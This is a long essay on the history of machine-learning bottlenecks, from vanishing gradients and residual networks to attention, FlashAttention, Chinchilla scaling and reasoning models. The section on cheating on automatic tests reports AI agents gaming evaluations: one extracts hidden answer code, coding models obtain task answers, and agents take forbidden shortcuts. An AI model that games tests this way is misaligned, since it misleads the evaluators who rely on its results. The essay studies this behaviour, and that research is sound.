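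This limit was hidden at first, because nobody could observe gradients shrinking until people trained networks with them. But anyone who understood backpropagation in 1986 could have predicted it by doing the multiplication above. Backpropagation did not make anything worse, since people could hardly train deep networks at all before it.

Researchers found several partial remedies. One was the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs. Another was to choose starting weights that would keep signals from growing or shrinking from layer to layer. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio derived a rule for this in 2010 by assuming that each unit's output is proportional to its input.

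The two remedies did not quite fit together. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that a rectifier removes about half of the signal's variance at every layer, which the 2010 rule did not allow for. Over 22 layers this makes the signal about two thousand times too small, but the network still trained. Over 30 layers it is tens of thousands of times too small, and training stalled completely. Combining the remedies had created this problem, and it was easy to fix by doubling the variance of the starting weights.

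Ioffe and Szegedy proposed a more general remedy, batch normalisation, in the same month, February 2015. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and this method rescales the input to each unit to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the batch. The network then learns how far to stretch or shift the result. With this change, a leading image classifier reached its original accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

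Batch normalisation also created a problem. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) observed that the method cannot work with batches of one example, and that averages over a small batch may not represent the whole data set. Ioffe and Szegedy had foreseen part of this. Their method makes the result for one picture depend on the others in its batch, so they replaced the batch averages with fixed ones after training.

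### Deeper networks with larger errors

With the corrected starting weights, He and his co-authors could train a network of 30 layers, but it did worse than one with 14. Its top-ranked label was wrong for 38.56 per cent of test pictures, against 33.82 per cent for the shallower network. They suggested that they might be adding layers in the wrong way or that the task might be too easy to need so many. For their best system, they made the layers wider instead of adding more.

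The same four researchers returned to the problem that December in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). They compared networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 1.28 million for training. A network with 34 layers made more errors than one with 18, both on new pictures and on the pictures used to train it.

Overfitting could not explain this. An overfitted network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas the 34-layer network did worse than the 18-layer one on both. The result is odd because a deeper network can always match a shallower one if it contains the same layers and each additional layer passes its input on unchanged. A solution at least as good therefore existed, but training did not find it. He and his co-authors called this the degradation problem.

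Their account of how the degradation problem came to light closely resembles the bottleneck claim. Better starting weights and normalisation had largely dealt with vanishing gradients, and when deeper networks began to converge, the degradation problem "has been exposed". But one of the earlier reports they credit complicates this account. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (He and Sun, 2014) described the problem in December 2014, two months before the papers on batch normalisation and corrected starting weights. When He and Sun added layers to an image classifier, its error fell from 34.5 to 33.9 per cent with four extra layers, then rose to 34.2 per cent with eight. The training error also got worse.

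So researchers could see the symptom before the 2015 remedies, but the remedies made a better diagnosis possible. In 2014, vanishing gradients might still have caused it. In December 2015, Kaiming He and his co-authors used batch normalisation, checked that the gradients were not vanishing, and found that training for three times as long did not help. Degradation therefore counts as a hidden limit, but relieving the earlier limit mainly showed that it was a separate problem from vanishing gradients.

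Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, who were working on the same problem, reported in *Highway Networks* (May 2015) that ordinary networks got worse at recognising handwritten digits as the number of layers rose from 10 to 100, even with the corrected starting weights. In July they described the remaining problems of very deep networks as perhaps "less fundamental" than vanishing gradients in recurrent networks. They blamed the poor flow of signals and gradients through many layers, an explanation close to the one He and his co-authors later thought unlikely.

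### Residual connections

The solution that He and his co-authors proposed was to add the input of a group of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input, F(x) is what the layers calculate, and y is the output passed to the next group. Suppose the input is 3.0 and the best output is 3.1. Ordinary layers have to learn to produce 3.1, but with the shortcut they only have to learn the difference, or residual, of 0.1. If a group has nothing useful to add, training can push its weights towards zero, and the input passes through unchanged. This makes it easy for a deeper network to imitate a shallower one.

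The shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation, so the comparison with ordinary networks is unusually fair. These are the percentages of ImageNet validation pictures for which the network's first guess was wrong:

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Without shortcuts | 27.94 | 28.54 |
| With shortcuts | 27.88 | 25.03 |

The effects of depth and shortcuts are some of the best evidence for a bottleneck in the history of machine learning. Shortcuts barely changed accuracy at 18 layers, where degradation was not yet a problem, though they did speed up learning. Extra layers did not improve accuracy without shortcuts. Adding both removed about a tenth of the errors. Depth and shortcuts were therefore complements, in the sense used in the economic models.

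With shortcuts, deeper networks kept improving, and error fell to 21.43 per cent at 152 layers. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of pictures, He and his co-authors trained a network of 1,202 layers. It made almost no errors in training, but its error on new pictures was 7.93 per cent, against 6.43 per cent for a network of 110 layers. They thought the likely cause was overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights for only 50,000 training pictures. If so, the limit after degradation was one of the oldest known problems in the field. They had deliberately left out the strong remedies for it that others used on this data set.

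Researchers found the remedy, shortcut connections, before they had a full explanation. In 2015, Kaiming He and his co-authors conjectured that deep networks without shortcuts learn exponentially slowly, and left the reasons for later work. In 2021, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* proposed that shortcuts raise the best ratio of a network's depth to its width, but this hypothesis still needed testing.

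These discoveries could probably have come in a different order. Highway networks also have shortcuts, but with a gate that learns how much of the input to copy and how much to transform. Srivastava and colleagues took the idea from long short-term memory, a recurrent design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber invented in the 1990s to deal with vanishing gradients. Srivastava's group trained highway networks of up to 100 layers, and a simple starting value for the gates was enough to make training work with several choices of starting weights and activation functions. If researchers had adopted such shortcuts ten years earlier, they might never have had to work so hard on starting weights.

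Accuracy also improved while degradation remained unsolved. The winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest failed to include the right category among its five best guesses for 6.66 per cent of the test pictures. By February 2015, Kaiming He and his colleagues had reduced this to 4.94 per cent with wider layers, a modified rectifier and other changes. In December they reached 3.57 per cent with residual networks. The first step cut the error rate by 26 per cent, and the second, which took longer, cut it by 28 per cent. Degradation was the bottleneck for making networks deeper, but it was not holding back image recognition as a whole.

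### Hand-designed image features

In the 2000s, most image-recognition systems worked in two stages. First, a hand-designed procedure turned the picture into a list of features, such as the directions of edges in each small patch. Then a fairly simple program learned to use those features to tell categories apart. In *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, the AI researcher Tim Pearce identifies the quality of the features as the main bottleneck of this period.

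AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, was an eight-layer neural network that learned its own features from the pixels, with no separate first stage to extract them. Allowed five guesses per picture, it was wrong about 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the best entry with hand-designed features. Researchers had bypassed the bottleneck by making hand-designed features unnecessary for image recognition, without first making them good enough.

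AlexNet used the same basic design that LeCun had used for zip codes in 1989. It added rectifiers and a newer method of reducing overfitting, trained on more than a million labelled pictures, and ran on graphics processors (GPUs), chips developed mainly for video games. It also used far more computing power than the networks of the 1980s. Because so much changed at once, the result alone doesn't show which changes mattered most, or whether AlexNet needed all of them.

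Pearce says the next bottleneck was the amount of labelled data people could collect. This limit was already known. ImageNet's creators had organised the labelling of millions of pictures before 2012 because they thought existing collections were too small.

### Do researchers have to sidestep a bottleneck?

Pearce divides recent machine learning into three eras: hand-designed features in the 2000s, networks trained on labelled data in the 2010s, and networks that learn from unlabelled data in the 2020s. He argues from this history that an era ends only when researchers avoid its bottleneck with a new approach, never because they ease it. In the 2000s, for example, most people working on images tried to design better features, but the field moved on when others trained networks on labelled data instead.

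The rule fits both AlexNet and the move from rules written by experts to learning from examples. Chess is a counterexample if a program that beats the world champion counts as a new era, because faster machines widened the bottleneck in search while the basic approach stayed much the same. The remedies for vanishing gradients also seem to have widened a bottleneck. Rectifiers, better starting weights and batch normalisation all kept backpropagation and made it work through more layers.

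Residual connections are hard to classify. They sidestepped degradation, since nobody had found out how to train equally deep networks without shortcuts, but they also widened a bottleneck by letting researchers keep adding layers to the same kind of network. If both descriptions are fair, the rule is not very informative in this case.

Pearce could answer that his rule is about the transitions between eras, and that all the work on depth took place within the second one. That would protect the rule but make it nearly true by definition, because he defines the eras by their approach to building models, so an era can hardly end without a new approach. Testing the rule would require defining eras in another way, for example by jumps in measured performance, and then finding what caused those jumps. Pearce also warns that extrapolating from three eras is risky.

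Even in the cases that fit, overcoming one bottleneck could depend on easing others first. AlexNet could do without hand-designed features only because other people had already eased the shortages of labelled pictures and computing power. A researcher who followed Pearce's advice in 2005 and trained a deep network with the pictures and processors then available would probably have been disappointed.

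The history also counts against the idea that an hour's work on the bottleneck produces more progress than an hour's work elsewhere. Researchers spent years on image features, which Pearce says were the limiting factor, but the largest gain came from people working on something else.

### Ideas that waited for computing power

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" offers a simpler explanation of the same events. He argues that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better. His examples include chess, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, the main ideas behind AlexNet existed by 1989, but computers were not powerful enough for it until more than twenty years later.

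This reading has a good deal of support. Lighthill had already named limited computing power as one reason why robots of his day worked in tiny artificial worlds, such as a table top with coloured blocks. Computing power was still scarce forty years later, when Kaiming He and Jian Sun wrote in 2014 that the time available for training was "still a major bottleneck for experimental research". The following February, Kaiming He and his co-authors began training extremely deep networks and saw signs of degradation on the training pictures, but lacked the computing power to finish the runs. With more compute, they might have identified the problem months earlier.

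But computing power does not explain everything. The 34-layer networks with and without shortcuts needed almost the same amount of computation, yet the error rate was 3.5 percentage points lower with shortcuts. Longer training of the network without shortcuts did not close the gap. He and Sun also built a network that made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet with 40 per cent less computation. Sutton might reply that such ideas matter because they let researchers make good use of more computing power. That is true of residual networks, and it would make ideas and computing power complements.

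Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, put more weight on the type of computer in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery". She argues that a research idea may win because it suits the hardware and software of its time rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications that a computer can do in parallel, but the standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s did most of their work one step at a time. GPUs happened to suit neural networks much better. On her account, the solution came largely from outside the field, which differs from Hughes's picture of inventors gathering around the lagging part and correcting it.

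Hooker's argument also makes it harder to judge the approaches that lost. An idea that looked like a dead end may only have lacked suitable hardware, and this is hard to test without building the hardware. Symbolic AI did get some hardware of its own in the 1980s, when several companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language McCarthy created for AI research. Those machines made expert systems run faster, but people still had to write the rules.

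## From translation models to AI agents, 2014–2026

Today's AI agents descend from networks that researchers built in 2014 to translate English into French. People often describe progress since then as a chain of bottlenecks, in which each solution exposed the next problem. Papers document all the main steps, and most include measurements, so we can check whether each supposed limit held results back and whether removing it helped expose the next problem.

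### One vector for every sentence

The translation networks of 2014 had two parts. An encoder read the source sentence word by word and turned it into a vector, a list of numbers. A decoder then wrote the translation from that vector. The vector had the same length for every sentence, so a sixty-word sentence had to fit into as many numbers as a six-word one.

In September 2014, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues showed in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* that the translations got much worse as sentences got longer. They suspected that the vector was too small for a long sentence. A second weakness was that the network knew only the 30,000 most frequent words of each language. On BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one, the network scored 13.92, compared with 33.30 for Moses, a conventional system that translated phrase by phrase. On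 sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, the scores were 27.03 and 35.40, so the gap shrank from 19 points to 8.

The same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, called the fixed-length vector a bottleneck and replaced it with a method now known as attention. Their encoder keeps a separate vector, h, for each source word. Before the decoder writes word i of the translation, it gives every source word j a weight, α, and takes the weighted average:

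cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ

The weights add up to 1, and the network learns to set them. For example, when it translates "the man" as "l'homme", it can use information about "man" to choose the right form of "the".

With the same training data, the score rose from 17.82 to 26.75. The new network's translations were as good for sentences of 50 words or more as for shorter ones. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The old network mistranslated the end to say that the right depended on his state of health, while the new one translated it correctly.

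So the vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. For translation in general, it was one of two large limits:

| BLEU score | All sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length vector | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Moses | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Attention added about 9 points, and so did leaving out the sentences with unknown words. Moses gained only 2 points from leaving them out, so the remaining sentences were not much easier. If the vector had been the only bottleneck, knowing all the words would hardly have helped while the vector remained. Some of the 9 points from adding attention may also have come from the new encoder, which read each sentence in both directions.

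Attention created a new problem by adding computation, since the network has to calculate a weight for every pair of source word and translated word. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but warned, years before it caused serious trouble, that it might rule out other uses.

### Step-by-step computation

Attention left another limit in place. A recurrent network must process a sentence one word at a time, but a GPU is fast only when it does thousands of calculations at once. By 2016 several groups were designing networks to get around this known limit. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues went furthest in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) with the transformer, which has no recurrent layers and relies on attention to relate the words of a sentence to one another.

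In a transformer, each word has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies each query by every key to get a score, turns the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V contain the vectors of all the words, so a GPU can process the whole sentence at once. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. Dividing by √d deals with a small problem that the method itself created. Scores grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would make the gradients almost vanish. In their model d was 64, so they divided by 8.

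"Attention Is All You Need" compared the transformer with earlier systems at translating English into German. It estimated the computation used in training from the training time and the speed of the GPUs.

| System | Reads word by word | BLEU | Training cost (10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | Yes | 24.6 | 23 |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | 26.03 | 20 |
| Convolutional network | No | 25.16 | 9.6 |
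| Transformer, standard | No | 27.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, large | No | 28.4 | 23 |

*Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, a survey first published in August 2017, called step-by-step encoding one of the bottlenecks of the older systems. The table supports this only in part. The convolutional network already avoided reading word by word, and it took less than half as much computation to train as Google's recurrent system, but its translations were only slightly better. The mixture of experts, which still read word by word, translated better than the convolutional network, so something else about the transformer must have helped. One possibility is that attention connects any two words directly, whereas in a recurrent network information must pass through every word between them. But these systems differ in many ways, so the table cannot separate the causes.

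The transformer removed the need to process text one step at a time only for reading and training. It still writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced it, listed less sequential writing as a goal for later work. Most language models still write this way, but they have improved enormously.

### Long texts and memory traffic

Comparing every pair of words took little computation for single sentences, but it became a serious limit when people wanted models to process long documents. For n tokens with vectors of length d, an attention layer needs about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². At the standard transformer's d of 512, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer for a text of 50 tokens, the same number at 512 tokens, and nearly 200 times as many at 100,000.

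A text of 1,000 tokens has a million attention scores. A text of 100,000 tokens is 100 times as long but has 10,000 times as many scores, or 10 billion. At two bytes each, these take up 20 gigabytes. A transformer computes several such sets of scores in every layer, and the A100, a leading GPU in 2022, had only 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory.

Many researchers tried to reduce the arithmetic, for instance by calculating only some of the scores. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *FlashAttention* that many of these approximate methods saved no time, because their designers ignored the time a GPU spends moving data. The A100 GPU has a small on-chip memory that is about ten times as fast as its main memory. Standard attention writes the whole table of scores to the main memory, reads it back to calculate the weights, writes the weights to the main memory, and reads them back.

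FlashAttention splits the calculation into blocks that fit into the fast memory, so it never stores the whole table. The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores in its row. The program therefore keeps a running total for each row and corrects the earlier results as new blocks come in. During training, it recalculates the scores when it needs them again. This takes more arithmetic but gives exactly the same result as standard attention. For a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and texts of 1,024 tokens, the figures were:

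| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (billion operations) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The arithmetic increased by 13 per cent, yet the running time fell by 82 per cent. This is the clearest evidence of a bottleneck in the whole chain. As Dao and colleagues made the blocks larger, the program moved less data and ran faster, until the bottleneck shifted to other factors, such as arithmetic, at a block size of about 256.

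As Amdahl's law implies, whole models gained less than attention did. With FlashAttention, training the medium-sized GPT-2 took 6.9 days, compared with 11.5 days for the faster of two existing programs. FlashAttention also enabled a transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test in which a model reads a picture pixel by pixel, as a sequence of about 16,000 tokens, and has to tell whether a path connects two points. The model got 61.4 per cent right, whereas earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than chance.

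Memory traffic had always been a limit. Earlier work had found that it slowed down most operations in transformers, but people working on approximate methods had mostly overlooked it. FlashAttention then created a problem for programmers, who had to write low-level GPU code for every new variant of attention, and that code might not work on another type of GPU. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) explains that arithmetic and memory traffic both still increase with the square of the sequence length, although the traffic starts from a much lower level.

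### Too little data for the size of the model

Developers of large language models also had to decide how to divide their computing power between model size and training text. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of tokens it trains on. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to use most of any increase in computing power for larger models. They recommended that a lab with ten times the computing power make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Several of the largest models that followed trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

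Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the prediction error, or loss, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with a perfect model, and A, B, α and β are constants that they estimated from the results. A larger model reduces only the second term, and more text reduces only the third. The sum behaves like the two algorithms in the growth-spurt model of Cunningham and colleagues, because if only N grows, the error cannot fall below E plus the third term. The best use of extra computing power was to increase model size and the amount of text equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for ten times the computing power.

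They tested this with two models that took about the same amount of computing power to train. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while the new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 per cent right and Gopher 60.0. Forecasters had predicted in 2021 that the best score in June 2023 would be 63.4 per cent, and Chinchilla beat that 15 months early. It also took less computing power to run because it was smaller.

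This is strong evidence that the amount of training text was holding these models back, though it comes from only two large training runs, which also differed in smaller ways, such as the training algorithm. The limit does not fit any of the three classes well. It was not known, but no earlier limit had hidden it, because anyone with enough computing power could have found it in 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the mistake to how Kaplan's group measured short training runs. The changes that training makes to the weights normally shrink towards the end of a run. Kaplan's group took some of its measurements in the middle of long runs, before the changes had shrunk, which made training on less text look worse than it was. This contributed to the group's conclusion that model size should grow faster than the amount of text.

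Text was plentiful at the time, but labs had chosen to use little of it. Under the new rule, a model with a trillion weights needed 21 trillion tokens, and Hoffmann and colleagues named the collection of large, high-quality data sets as the next task. The supply of text was therefore already a known limit when they published their solution.

Their rule also covers only how to get the lowest loss for a given training cost. It leaves out the cost of running the model, which matters more to some developers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some have since trained small models on far more text than the rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run.

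### Models that did not follow instructions

A translation network always translates because it was trained only on translation. The general language models that followed learned to predict the next token of any text. If a user asked for a packing list, such a model might produce one, or it might continue with more questions, as a web page of questions would. Replacing training for one task with training on general text created this problem.

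OpenAI's solution was InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compared answers to the same request, and further training made GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, more likely to produce the kind of answer they preferred. Raters found that InstructGPT's answers were more appropriate than GPT-3's and followed explicit constraints in the request more reliably.

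The two models had the same architecture and differed only in the training on human data, so the improvement came from that training rather than from a larger or better-designed network. But GPT-3 was already good at predicting text, and its failure to follow instructions was a limit only because people wanted an assistant.

Human judgement then became a limit itself. Comparing answers takes time because people have to read each one, and few people can reliably judge a long mathematical argument. Both difficulties were evident from the method itself.

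### Reasoning and checkable answers

A computer can check the answers to many mathematical problems by comparing them with known solutions, and it can check a program by running it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Like InstructGPT, R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. R1-Zero's reward came from fixed rules. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that was later updated, explains that one rule rewarded correct answers and another rewarded setting out the reasoning in the right format. Nobody had to write example solutions or rate the reasoning.

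DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero became strong at reasoning. This suggests that human-written examples of reasoning were not necessary, at least for a base model that had already learned from a vast amount of text. But that base model, DeepSeek-V3, was itself the product of much other work, so the result does not show that the type of reward had been the only thing holding reasoning back.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, particularly English and Chinese. Its training created these problems, because the base model had learned several languages and the rewards gave it no reason to stick to one or to write clearly. For the full version, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then added a reward for using one language consistently. It also trained the model on the best of many answers the model had produced, and finished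 with another round of reinforcement learning that included rewards based on human preferences. Checkable answers had reduced the need for human judgement in mathematics and programming, but DeepSeek still relied on human judgement for everything its rules did not cover.

### Cheating on automatic tests

Automatic checks are also the usual way to measure what AI agents can do, but measuring this has become harder as agents have learned to exploit the checks. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with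 the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave them out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

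METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three figures as robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval was so wide. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI provided, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

This limit is on what researchers know about AI systems, and the systems can keep improving while it remains. But if researchers cannot distinguish 11 hours from 270, they may not be able to tell whether relieving a bottleneck has produced a jump.

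Cheating could be a side effect of training on automatic scores. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earns the reward more likely, and a program that passes the tests by a trick earns as much as one that does the job. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answers to some tasks, mostly hard ones, and argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked the answers.

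That explanation is plausible, but observing finished models cannot confirm it. The best experiment would train two copies of a model, one on tests it can pass only by doing the work and the other on tests with loopholes, and then compare how often they cheat in a new setting. Gui did not do this. Other causes may also contribute. A more capable model finds loopholes that a weaker one would miss, and METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

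*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts, and the agents cheated in 20.8 to 76.1 per cent of cases. A prompt that asked for valid work reduced the rate by only about 6 percentage points, and one model cheated more often with it. This suggests that the cheating is not just a misunderstanding that a clearer request would fix. The rate also ranged from 16 per cent on one type of task to 82 per cent on another, so a model's training alone does not determine how often it cheats.

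Researchers had seen the general problem by 2016, when OpenAI described a program that played a boat-racing game and earned more points by driving in circles than by finishing the race. Cheating by coding agents is therefore probably a created problem, but a foreseeable one. To measure such cheating, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This method detects only the kinds of cheating that its designers anticipated.

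### The hindsight objection

Anyone who works backwards from today's agents will find a chain of improvements, because every successful system has predecessors that each improved on something. They would find a chain even if progress had come from many unrelated improvements, because historians pick out only the ones that led to the present. If AI systems that keep learning after release become common, a later historian may add memory to the end of this chain and drop something that seems essential now.

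The publication dates are evidence against a chain in which solving each bottleneck exposes the next. The papers on Chinchilla and InstructGPT both came out in March 2022, and FlashAttention followed in May. The three groups worked on different limits at about the same time, and none had to wait for the others. OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, which had trained on 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the roughly 4 trillion that Chinchilla's rule would recommend. Researchers could therefore teach a model to follow instructions before fixing the shortage of training data. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning didn't depend on InstructGPT's kind of training either, since it started from a base model that hadn't gone through it.

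The chain also leaves out much of the work that mattered. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can be very large without a matching increase in computation. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had published the version in the translation table earlier in 2017, and by 2022 Google had built a mixture-of-experts transformer with 1.7 trillion weights. Other researchers let models look up passages in a large collection of text, which Hoffmann and colleagues credit with raising the effective amount of training data about tenfold. That work eased the shortage of data before Chinchilla showed how serious it was. Researchers also largely solved the problem of unknown words, which had lowered the first translation networks' scores as much as the fixed-length vector had, by splitting rare words into common pieces. The transformer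 used this method as well as the shortcut connections from residual networks, so it drew on several lines of work.

Researchers also tried to solve the first bottleneck without attention. Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014), in *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation*, improved the translation of long sentences by splitting them into short clauses and translating each separately. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*, found that a deeper network without attention beat an earlier four-layer one at nearly all sentence lengths, though it fell behind their version with attention on very long sentences. These results strengthen the case that long sentences were a real problem, since several people attacked it in different ways, but weaken the idea that progress had to stop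 until somebody invented attention.

Researchers predicted one bottleneck too early. Those working on approximate attention assumed that transformers were slow because of the growing amount of arithmetic. But at the lengths most models then used, FlashAttention did more arithmetic than standard attention and was still much faster. Some approximate methods did overtake it on texts of more than about 1,000 tokens, and the amount of arithmetic matters again at 100,000 tokens.

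The chain makes two claims at each step: that the limit held results back, and that relieving the previous limit brought it out.

| Limit | Did it hold results back? | Did relieving the previous limit bring it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length vector | Yes, for long sentences | First in the chain |
| Step-by-step computation | Partly, mainly by raising the cost of training | No, recurrent networks had always had it |
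| Cost of attention | Yes, mainly through memory traffic | Yes, attention created the quadratic cost, though memory traffic was an older limit |
| Too little training data | Yes | No, a mistaken estimate led labs to it |
| Not following instructions | Yes, for use as an assistant | No, the solution worked on a model with too little data |
| Multi-step reasoning | Probably | Only in part, because checkable answers replaced some human judgement |
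| Cheating on tests | Yes, for measuring ability | Probably, as a side effect of automatic rewards |

The claim that AI research progresses through successive bottlenecks holds up fairly well. Researchers identified the limits of the fixed-length vector and the cost of attention before they relieved them, or at the same time. The claim that solving one bottleneck leads to another holds clearly only for attention, which brought a quadratic cost, and probably for automatic rewards, which brought cheating. In both cases, the solution created the new problem. None of the main steps clearly revealed a limit that had already existed but been hidden.

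## Measuring where AI progress came from

The history of language models shows that researchers relieved some real bottlenecks, but not how much of the total progress came from doing so. The bottleneck account looks much stronger if a handful of changes brought most of the gains than if thousands of small improvements did.

Researchers have tried to measure the sources of AI progress in two ways. In statistical decomposition, they use the published results of many past models to estimate how much of the improvement correlates with extra computing power, and attribute the rest to better methods. In ablation, they remove one innovation from a working system, retrain it, and measure how much worse it performs. In both cases, they usually express a gain as the factor by which it reduces the computation needed, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation has a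 gain of 3.

Most of these measurements cover only pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, and they miss some important advances. Neither FlashAttention nor InstructGPT's training counts as a gain, because FlashAttention saved time rather than arithmetic, and InstructGPT's training made models more useful without reducing the compute needed for pretraining.

### Decomposing past progress

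Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann's formula, which predicts a model's error from its number of weights, N, and its amount of training text, D. They then assumed that better methods make each weight and each token count for more as the years pass:

effective N = N × e^(at), effective D = D × e^(bt)

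Here t is the time in years since a reference date, and a and b are rates estimated from the data. The computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, so efficiency rose almost threefold a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency multiplying by between about 5 and 1.8 each year.

Between 2014 and 2023, the gains from better methods add up to about 22,000 times, or roughly 14 doublings, while the computing power that developers used grew about a million times, or roughly 20 doublings.

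This design reveals little about bottlenecks because it assumes steady progress. Ho and his co-authors did check whether the rate changed at the start of any year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, showed a pronounced difference, and they did not consider the results strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They also estimated that the transformer contributed a 7.2-fold gain, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46. Measured in doublings, that is about a fifth of the total gain, or nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

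Anson Ho has since become more doubtful about the estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he concedes that his model wrongly assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given date. One critic, Parker Whitfill, says the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho found published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His own best guess, which includes training after the pretraining stage, is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for models that caught up with earlier ones between 2023 and 2025. "About 3 times a year" is therefore a reasonable but imprecise figure for pretraining up to 2023.

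### Removing one innovation at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They trained a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

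| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's changes | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedule | Under 1.05 |

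None of these looks like a bottleneck. Together they seem to matter more, but their combined effect is smaller than the product of their separate effects. When Gundlach and his co-authors reverted four components at once, the separate results predicted a 3.55-fold loss. The measured loss was only 1.33-fold, or 2.7-fold by another reading of the same training runs. Reverting to an LSTM, the recurrent design that preceded the transformer, produced a 7.9-fold loss, whereas the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold loss.

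They give the example of a Model T engine, which would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing each old part in a modern car would therefore exaggerate the importance of every new part. This is a general weakness of ablation as evidence for bottlenecks. When parts depend on one another, removing any of them can do serious damage, so each can look decisive.

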